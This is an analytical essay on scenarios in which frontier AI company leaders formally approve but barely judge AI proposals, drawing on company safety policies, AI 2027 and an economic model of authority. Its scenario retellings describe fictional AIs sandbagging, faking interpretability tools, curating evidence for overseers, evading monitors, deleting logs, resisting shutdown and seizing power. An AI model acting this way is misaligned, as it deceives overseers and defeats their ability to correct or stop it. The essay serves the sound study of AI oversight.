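# AI systems as de facto decision makers inside the leading AI company: scenarios of nominal human approval

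## Who decides inside a frontier AI company, and what scenarios are for

A rubber-stamp scenario is a story about advanced AI in which people keep the right to decide but approve nearly everything their AI systems propose. These people are usually the leaders of a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable AI systems, and usually of "the leading lab", the company furthest ahead of its rivals. No AI system rebels and everyone keeps their position, unlike in takeover scenarios, where AI gains control against people's will by deception or force. How plausible a rubber-stamp scenario is depends a good deal on ordinary facts about these companies, especially what decisions they make and who approves them.

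Suppose that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has trained a model more capable than its last, and its researchers want to use it on their own code and experiments before any customer has it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets the rules for that decision. Version 3.4 took effect in July. Experts on the staff assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment as well. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy the model. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors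 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only when the argument for going ahead rests largely on the claim that the model adds little to the risks already posed by other companies' systems.

Anthropic can start using a model internally before this procedure is complete. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it deploys a model internally between two reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer is still responsible for approving the deployment, but the wider review waits for the next report, which has to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. If Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The officer's approval can therefore come weeks or months before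 the document that justifies it. According to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose objections thezvi relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

AI also helps produce the evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes AI systems that generate the data and environments for testing new models and then summarise, filter and analyse the results. Anthropic expects AI's role to grow. Its policy provides for a stage at which AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, and it recommends that developers then examine whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. By then, the two people who sign may be reading a case that AI selected, tested and wrote up.

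### Agents, internal deployment and AI R&D

AI agents do most of the AI work in this example. They are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing code or running experiments. According to a company count quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that some may never be released. In a rubber-stamp scenario, the internal system matters more than any product because it does the company's research and advises its leaders. It is also the system outsiders know least about.

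AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, including safety and security research as well as capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Under the paper's definition of oversight, a person oversees AI R&D only to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it, so a signature alone does not prove oversight.

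### Three kinds of decision

Leaders of a frontier AI company make decisions about research, strategy and safety. The research agenda sets which questions staff and AI agents pursue, which experiments they run and how much computing power each line of work gets. Strategy covers when to train and release models, how fast to move relative to rivals and what to ask of governments. Safety judgments are about whether the evidence supports a risky step, such as deploying a model or loosening the monitoring of agents.

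A single decision often belongs to all three. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. As Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. The decision changed a research timetable and gave up some competitive ground for safety reasons. Outsiders can see that Amodei took responsibility for it, but they can't see who drafted the options.

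The research agenda has the least formal procedure of the three. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the higher-level directions of research. They list chief scientists among the senior staff who make the major go/no-go decisions, along with chief executives, responsible scaling officers, and safety and security committees. The chief executive sets strategy and answers to the board.

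Safety judgments have the most detailed rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these judgments through the process described above. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The trust can also demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

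OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards that a model needs under the *Preparedness Framework*. The group may advise approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. For models that reach the framework's "Critical" capability level, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them. The framework predates much of what now happens inside the company, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

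At both companies, then, experts prepare the case and a handful of executives decide it, while the board mostly oversees or is kept informed. A rubber-stamp scenario therefore requires only that those few executives stop judging the cases they receive.

Their judgment also carries more weight than before. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unconditional promise, and Anthropic now explains in each Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. A narrower commitment remains for the situation in which most of these scenarios take place. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI R&D,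 and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Someone has to judge whether the argument is strong and whether the lead is significant, and AI advice could shape both judgments.

### Handoff and the automation scale

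Handoff is the step-by-step transfer of AI R&D from people to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into three components. In the handoff of execution, agents do the work itself, including writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the reward signal that scores a model's outputs during training. In the handoff of review, agents check other agents for harmful behaviour and for the quality of their plans and results. The handoff of decision-making covers direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting is choosing which research questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization is making go or no-go decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as whether to approve a costly training run, deploy a model or weaken the oversight of agents.

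Direction-setting corresponds closely to the research agenda, and authorization covers most safety judgments. Company strategy fits the scheme poorly. A large training run needs authorization, but deciding to lobby for a law or race a competitor is not AI R&D, so a company could follow AI advice on such matters without changing its measured handoff.

Pistillo and colleagues consider decision-making the least advanced of the three components. They count handoff as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do everything without human involvement. A company whose chief executive signs every AI proposal unread would therefore not have completed handoff. They acknowledge this difficulty and propose that companies plant deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the approvers override.

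Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, offers a finer measure in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. Epoch AI's draft equivalent for AI R&D has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5. Pistillo and colleagues write these ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
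|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing. |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the way of working stays the same. |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything. |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; a person "still makes calls and stitches things together". |
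| AL4 | Leads | AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement. |

The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most here, as the Risk Report for the new model shows. At AL3, agents run the tests and draft sections, while a person chooses which tests count and puts the argument together. At AL4, the person asks for an assessment of whether the model is safe to deploy internally, receives a finished draft, and approves it or sends it back. The agents now make the many small choices about what to test and what to leave out. The person still "approves outputs" as the AL4 definition requires, whether they spend a week on the draft or a minute. Because the scale measures who does the work, it does not show whether approval is nominal, meaning that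 the person has the right to refuse but does not, or cannot, judge the proposal.

It is easy to read too much into the levels, because work at AL4 leaves approval with a person by definition. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues infer that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and deployment decisions, based on the share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads (26% in August 2026). That share is weak evidence for the inference, and the body of their own report finds that senior staff still make the large go/no-go decisions. Epoch AI also calls the ratings quite subjective. Its list covers choices such as which experiment to run next but not, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, whether to relax the monitoring of agents. An average can also hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

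### What a narrative scenario is

A narrative scenario describes one concrete path from the present to some later state, with actors, dates and decisions in order. An author who writes one about AI coming to run a company's research has to say in which month the chief scientist stops changing the AI's proposals, and why. That is much harder than asserting that the shift will happen, but it gives readers specific claims to dispute.

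*AI 2027*, the best-known recent example (discussed in the next section), has drawn this kind of criticism. According to Epoch AI, the scenario forecasts when AI will surpass human programmers by extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI objects that the tests behind the trend leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion of success. This dispute is about one assumption, and measurement can help settle it.

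A scenario is not an estimate of probability. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. The general mechanism can still be likely, because many other paths may lead to the same state, so a missed date or a wrong company name is only weak evidence against it. A scenario is also not a recommendation, and an author who describes executives signing whatever AI proposes may well be writing a warning.

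A scenario is most useful when broken down into the conditions it depends on. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent, one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could steer a company's research toward the kinds of models that people will find hardest to monitor. In a rubber-stamp version, the agent only proposes this and the chief scientist approves it. The proposal must then look good on whatever measure the chief scientist watches, the reviewers must miss the loss of monitorability or think it acceptable, and the chief scientist must lack the time or knowledge to ask about it. Experiments on human judgment provide evidence about some of these conditions, and company disclosures about others. Anthropic already claims to have a relevant check. By Mathur's account of the November announcement, the company assesses how monitorable a significant algorithmic advance is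 before using it in training. To remain plausible despite this check, the scenario would have to specify who carries out the assessment and how much of it the agents write.

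## How AI 2027 and other scenarios depict leaders approving AI decisions

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The scenario follows a fictional leading lab, OpenBrain, until its AI systems outperform people at every cognitive task. They wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, and leaders continue to approve AI proposals in both. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain slows down and at least some people keep control.

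### From managing agents to sitting on a board

At the start of 2027, OpenBrain's staff still decide most things. Agent-2, the newest model, is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. Its "research taste", the skill of choosing what to study, only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Each researcher therefore manages a team of agents, proposing a direction and judging the results of the agents' work. In March, OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The company keeps its engineers because research taste has proved hard to train.

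In AI 2027, human review of AI work weakens before human decision-making does. By April, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to help supervise it. Agent-3 also does part of its reasoning in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people can't read. The safety team can train and test honesty only where it can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, mainly on well-defined machine-learning tasks. Agent-3 passes those tests, but on more philosophical questions it tells people what they want to hear. When staff ask about the AI race, it gives a sober-sounding answer that current methods seem to be working. Agent-3 is trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain, not plotting against anyone, but this still makes it a poor adviser on questions its users can't check.

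By June most of the staff can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still propose ideas, but the agents often reply at once with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. The agents run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up the chain. People give high-level feedback and try to keep up, and research would still slow by half without them.

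Agent-3 also starts to advise on company strategy, suggesting how to allocate resources and manage relations with the government. Executives are sceptical at first but defer more as Agent-3 builds "a strong track record on short-term decisions". The AI Futures Project adds that Agent-3's habit of flattery makes it less helpful when a decision's effects are hard to evaluate.

That qualification is brief but important. An executive can see within weeks whether moving computing power to another project produced results, but may need years to find out whether a concession to the government was wise. If trust earned on the first kind of decision carries over to the second, executives will defer most confidently where they have the least evidence. The scenario covers the change in a few sentences and doesn't show a particular executive being won over, so this is one of the less developed steps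 in the story.

The government depends on OpenBrain in much the same way. In August the President, who is used to people flattering him and later betraying him, wonders whether the AI systems are doing the same. He asks whether it is safe to connect them to military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient, but he has no independent way to check.

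In September Agent-4 arrives. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so about a year passes inside the AI workforce every week. AI 2027 compares the staff's relationship with the AI systems to the board of directors' relationship with OpenBrain. A board can reject a plan or dismiss a chief executive, but it learns about the company mostly from the managers it supervises. Agent-4 has significant control over daily operations and handles the company's cybersecurity, while copies of the weaker Agent-3 check its code and report suspicious activity to people.

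These checks still work well enough to raise an alarm. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks (work on preventing misaligned AI), as if Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

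In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

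This vote is the most important approval in AI 2027, and it is genuine. The members hear both sides and know about the warning signs, and four of them vote to stop. The scenario doesn't describe Agent-4 lobbying anyone. The majority takes a risk because it fears losing a race, and that choice leaves it much less able to judge what Agent-4 produces next.

### Permission in the race ending

After the vote, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 until the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains. Agent-4's main task is to design its successor, and it secretly builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. When people ask about the research, Agent-4 says the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the work really is, which makes the excuse hard to disprove. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores. After some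 debate, OpenBrain approves Agent-5 for internal deployment in November.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-5 decides from then on what the approvers see. It uses the company's emails and internal messages to work out which evidence would make the committee call a halt and which would make it more trusting. It prevents the first kind from appearing and supplies plenty of the second. For example, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reveals what a model is thinking. The tool falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign, but it gives accurate results in every test case, so a committee member who tested it would be reassured.

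Agent-5 then presents polished prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, such as running power plants, developing products, lobbying the government and helping the military. The committee is delighted and grants it more autonomy in all these areas. The monitoring system stays in place, but Agent-5 designed much of it. The obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and nobody wants to pay more for a less capable model. People can still read all of Agent-5's code, but they can't understand it.

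Some decisions need no trickery. That same month, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty pausing AI development, and most Americans support negotiations. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while America is winning, and he agrees to continue the race.

In December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders start consulting Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Those who refuse lose ground to rivals who use it. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by now, but people could probably still shut it down if they tried, so it works through existing institutions instead, giving slightly slanted advice and trading favours. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

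By mid-2028 Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy and controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, so it effectively controls what they decide while they keep formal authority. A few sceptics complain that superintelligent AI wrote the safety cases, the documents arguing that a system is safe enough to use. Others answer that the cases are convincing and nothing bad has happened. One case, which argues that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests from the public, happens to be correct, but the officials who accept it have no better way of checking it than they had with the false ones.

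In AI 2027, the AIs seek human permission almost to the end. Agent-5 persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the generals overcome their discomfort about removing people from military decisions. In China, the local AI makes the same case. In 2029 both governments agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which the two misaligned AIs have secretly built to serve themselves. Early in 2030 Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. Months later it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It then keeps engineered, human-like creatures in imitation offices, where they read reports and approve everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

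The race ending of AI 2027 is both a rubber-stamp scenario and a takeover scenario. For more than two years, a misaligned AI achieves its goals by getting people's consent, and it uses mass violence only once it no longer needs their consent.

### AI advice in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the same committee meeting ends in a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, about five times the expertise it had before. The team isolates frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and asks each the same questions about its research. All claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand. When asked detailed follow-up questions, they tell contradictory lies. The team works out that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability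 and was hiding its discoveries, and the company shuts it down.

Here people recover the ability to judge, because they had the expertise to ask good questions and they stopped the AI from coordinating its answers. But Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President effectively closes the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so researchers can catch it plotting. By January 2028 they have used it to develop Safer-2, which is both aligned and readable. According to the AI Futures Project, AI does most of the intellectual work in this period and all of the coding. People read the experiment reports and safety cases and argue about them, because they don't yet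 trust the AI systems.

A month later, leaders are relying on AI again. OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Copies of Safer-3 predict the 100 questions each leader is most likely to ask and prepare full reports with summaries in advance. When the leaders ask how to proceed, Safer-3 offers three strategies: do nothing and let China get ahead, race hard for a decisive advantage, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then decides to race.

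The President clearly makes this decision himself, but Safer-3 supplies the list of options and labels the first with its worst consequence. Even an honest adviser can influence a decision by sorting and describing the options. To judge the list as well as choose from it, the President would need someone who could draw up a different one.

In April, Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than any human. The alignment researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. The safety case seems sound and the tests look good, but AI wrote most of both. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, the same reason that decided the vote in the race ending. AI 2027 stipulates that Safer-4 is aligned, so this approval turns out well, but the researchers can't know at the time that Safer-4 is aligned.

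At a summit in June, some of the American delegates wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them, and the Chinese delegates use laptops connected to their own model, DeepCent-2. The delegates go through the formalities while the two AI systems steer the negotiations. DeepCent-2 then secretly approaches Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China and proposes a private bargain. The two agree to divide the resources of space and to hide the means of enforcing the deal inside a public peace treaty. Both governments approve after Safer-4 gives the White House a full and accurate account and DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese leadership only about the treaty.

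American and Chinese leaders both accept a treaty that AI negotiated, so their approvals look alike from the outside. The Americans know what they are agreeing to and could turn it down, while the Chinese leaders are approving a cover story. The Americans had warned them that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned and offered a set of tests, which older Chinese models built and ran. The results indicated that DeepCent-2 was aligned. By then, DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security at the data centres for some time, and the American diplomats suspected that it had sabotaged the tests.

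The one kind of question people still control in this ending is who benefits from AI. The Oversight Committee now has between five and ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's AI systems should behave, and every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. During the 2028 election, enough members vote to give both parties roughly equal help from AI. These rules make it harder for one member to use AI against the others, but they don't help the committee judge whether the AI's advice is good.

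The slowdown ending closes with prosperity and space settlement, but leaves open whether the committee returns control of AI to democratic institutions or keeps it for good. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible. From spring 2028 onwards, people in this ending examine AI proposals little more closely than they do in the race ending. They fare better mainly because their AI is aligned, thanks to the few months in late 2027 when they could still check it.

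### Rival AI systems and the price of refusing

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) returns to the same fictional world. It gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals only a month behind and lets Agent-4 resist shutdown. It also shows leaders refusing more often.

The clearest case of AI running a company is DeepCent, the Chinese company in AI 2027. By October 2027 its model, Deep-1, is "de facto running the show." It handles security, writes the training code and chooses which experiments to run. The staff monitor Deep-1 but leave it to set the direction and carry out the work. When China steals a copy of Agent-4, the staff give it to Deep-1 to study and tell Deep-1 to be careful. Deep-1, which is itself misaligned, gets around the monitoring and forms an alliance with Agent-4.

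The US President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, to test each other for misalignment. The Department of Energy oversees the testing, but the AI systems devise and run hundreds of tests in a week, which would take human researchers months. Elara-3 is aligned and correctly concludes that Agent-4 is not. However, Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. Officials judge Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President has it shut down.

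China's experts review the same results with help from Deep-1, which nudges them to doubt the American findings. Its leaders freeze Agent-4 anyway as a precaution.

Leaders in both capitals say no based on evidence that AI has largely produced and partly corrupted. They can do so because each country has another model nearly as good. Agent-4 later reasons that the United States and China had less to lose by cutting it off than countries with no alternative. By contrast, OpenBrain's leaders in *AI 2027* had only the weaker Agent-3 to fall back on. A committee may be able to judge a proposal and still approve it because it would lose too much by refusing, so access to a second capable model could matter as much as better reviewers.

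Even so, the leaders' choices narrow. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world, gains influence over several governments' weapons and helps bring about an attack on an American data centre. American leaders are inclined to ignore the threats that follow, until Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal. It then negotiates one with the two misaligned AIs, which get rights to three quarters of space. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, and officials approve the deal because they see no other way forward. They understand the terms, but they took no part in the bargaining, and any refusal would come under the threat of war and biological weapons. The Chinese leadership approves the accompanying treaty without knowing about the division of space.

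The scenario's main author argues that decisions compound over time, so governments that consult an honest AI get better at pursuing their interests, while those that consult a misaligned one make steadily worse choices without noticing. Kokotajlo says the sequence feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the project's tabletop exercises. He also concedes a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 accepts its shutdown without resisting.

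Human approval plays a smaller part in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), which describes a model called U3 that rapidly automates R&D at the company that built it. People at the company worry about U3's alignment and its unreadable reasoning, but the company sets most of these concerns aside because of competition. U3 pretends to cooperate and then gains covert control of the company's infrastructure. Leaders' approval matters at the beginning, when they let the work continue, but U3 needs it much less once it secretly controls the infrastructure.

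The table compares the stories in which leaders continue to approve AI decisions. Each side of a treaty has its own row because the two sides' leaders approve under very different conditions.

| Story and AI | Decisions handed over | Who signs | Is the AI misaligned? | Could anyone still refuse? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending: Agent-5 | Research, then much of economic and military planning | Oversight Committee, the President and other officials | Yes, and it deceives them | Probably until the end of 2027, by shutting it down | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
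| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, American side: Safer-3 and Safer-4 | Design of successor models, strategic options, treaty terms | OpenBrain's leaders, the committee and the President | No | Yes, but they can't fully check the safety case | Prosperity; a small committee may keep power |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, Chinese side: DeepCent-2 | Treaty negotiations, military and government advice | Chinese leadership | Yes, and it deceives them | In principle, but tests wrongly clear the AI | AI helps overthrow the government |
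| Competing AIs, American side: Elara-3 | Alignment tests, treaty terms | The President and the White House | No | Yes, at the risk of war | People survive but lose three quarters of space |
| Competing AIs, Chinese side: Deep-1, later Deep-2 | Security, training code, choice of experiments | DeepCent's staff and Chinese leadership | Yes, and it deceives them | Yes at first; they freeze Agent-4 | The AI sells out the government, which falls |

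These outcomes closely follow the fourth column, whose entries the authors chose, so the table can't show how often nominal approval would lead to disaster. It does show that the people giving approval have little control over the outcome once they can no longer tell which kind of AI they have.

### What the authors say about likelihood and pace

Kokotajlo and his colleagues present *AI 2027* as a forecast and stress that they recommend neither ending. They think the vote to slow down is the better choice but disagree with many of the decisions that follow it. They say the slowdown ending depends on optimistic technical assumptions, a lot of luck and virtuous people winning power struggles, and that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like that outcome.

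AI 2027 is open about how much of it is guesswork. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI speeds up its own development and prediction becomes much harder. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating everyone at everything during 2027, but AI 2027 says this progress could happen about five times faster or slower. It compares forecasting events after October 2027 to predicting the moves of a far better chess player.

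The speed of AI progress affects how much time a company has to check the AI's advice before approving it. In AI 2027, about five months separate Agent-3's first strategic advice from Agent-5's control over the committee's evidence. At a fifth of that speed, the same change would take about two years, and the company could use the time to train reviewers and see how some of the AI's longer-term advice turned out. At five times the speed, the company would have a month, barely enough for the committee to commission an outside review.

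AI 2027 expects AI to reason in neuralese by the time it automates research. It acknowledges that if AI still reasons in mostly faithful English at that point, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". But it also considers it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. In that case there would be no memo and no leak, and the committee would have no particular reason to hold a vote.

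The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more than once since publishing *AI 2027*. At publication, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but its team's median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 the team moved its median forecast for an AI that outdoes the best human coders to a year and a half later. In April 2026 the project shifted towards earlier dates again. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", meaning that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the story, OpenBrain has superhuman coders by March 2027. The project's 2026 scenario keeps the old calendar for comparison, and its main author expects many of the same dynamics even if the events begin in 2030 or 2035. He thinks the speed of AI progress at that stage matters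 more than the starting date.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released its latest story, *AI 2040*, which it describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified agreement against runaway AI self-improvement, followed by a cautious decade of work on alignment in which the process stays reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan also calls for more transparency from AI companies and for spreading power across more companies and countries.

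In *AI 2040*, leaders refuse early, while they still can, and gain years to learn how to judge what AI proposes later. *AI 2040* presents this as plausible enough to aim for but does not claim that leaders would do it. In *AI 2027*, which the same group offered as a prediction, the committee's decision could have gone either way by a margin of two votes.

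## Formal authority, real authority and the test for who decides

By mid-2028 in the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs permission for high-level decisions but controls what the authorities decide. Economists have long studied this gap between permission and control in ordinary organisations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The people at the top could refuse, but they know much less about the projects than the people who propose them.

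### Why a sensible principal signs without looking

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent looks for projects and recommends one. Economists call anyone who acts on another's behalf an agent, so an AI adviser fits the role. Each party can put effort into studying the projects. The principal finds out which project is best for her with probability E, and the agent finds out which one it prefers with probability e.

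If the principal knows her best project, she chooses it, whatever the adviser recommends. If only the adviser knows, she accepts its recommendation, because she might choose something worse on her own. If neither knows, they do nothing. The adviser therefore has real authority when only it knows, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, even though the principal always keeps the right to overrule it.

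The principal's benefit from signing depends on congruence, written α. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. She gets her full benefit if they do and nothing if they don't.

With the full benefit set at 1, she can expect E + (1 − E)eα, minus the cost of studying. Learning her best project gives her 1, but relying on the adviser would have given her αe on average, so studying gains her only 1 − αe. She therefore has less reason to study the projects herself when the adviser knows more or when she trusts it more.

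A worked example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that studying reduces the principal's payoff by E²/2. Her best choice is then E = 1 − αe. Aghion and Tirole assume that the loss from studying rises infinitely steeply as she approaches certainty, which this formula ignores. They also let the adviser choose how hard to work, while the example treats e as fixed by the AI's capability. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for a real company. In both columns the principal believes that α is 0.9.

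| | Weaker adviser | Stronger adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser knows its preferred project (e) | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the principal knows hers (E) | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Adviser's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Benefit she expects, before the cost of studying | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Benefit she gets if α is really 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

She trusts both advisers equally and the stronger one is no more persuasive, but it knows more, so she studies less and its real authority is almost four times the weaker one's. She is better off with the stronger adviser if her trust is justified. Otherwise, her loss equals the adviser's real authority multiplied by the error in her estimate of α. If she overestimates α by 0.7, she loses about 0.16 with the weaker adviser and 0.62 with the stronger one. Had she known that the stronger adviser's congruence was only 0.2, she would have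 raised E to 0.80 and ended up with about 0.52, net of the extra effort, instead of 0.28.

She might discover the mistake over time. Across 1,000 decisions with the stronger adviser, she would expect to know better and overrule it about 11 times. If the true α were 0.2, she would overrule it about 86 times, which should make her suspicious. But this check only works if the adviser behaves the same way whether or not she studies the case. An AI that could predict which proposals she would study could give honest advice on those and pursue its own preferences on the rest.

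The example also understates the risk, because the worst outcome for the principal is that she gains nothing. Authorization decisions at a frontier AI company can turn out much worse. If a good proposal brings a benefit of 1 and a bad one a loss of L, signing without reading is worthwhile on average only when α is greater than L/(1 + L). If the loss is as large as the benefit, she can rely on the adviser when α is above 0.5. If the loss is 99 times as large, she needs α above 0.99 and should otherwise refuse anything she hasn't studied.

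If some projects would harm her, she can also refuse to sign until the adviser shows that its proposal isn't one of them, as Aghion and Tirole point out. This works if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it instantly and without effort or expense. A safety case is supposed to give leaders this kind of assurance. If they can't follow its argument or check its evidence, it is what economists call soft information, and leaders are left with another recommendation from the same adviser.

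Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss's loss of control also has a benefit, because subordinates have more reason to look for good projects when the boss rarely interferes. They conclude that the best-run firms keep their managers somewhat overloaded for this reason. An AI adviser probably doesn't lose motivation when people overrule it. If so, a frontier AI company benefits less from its leaders' inattention than a firm with human subordinates does.

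### The steps of a decision

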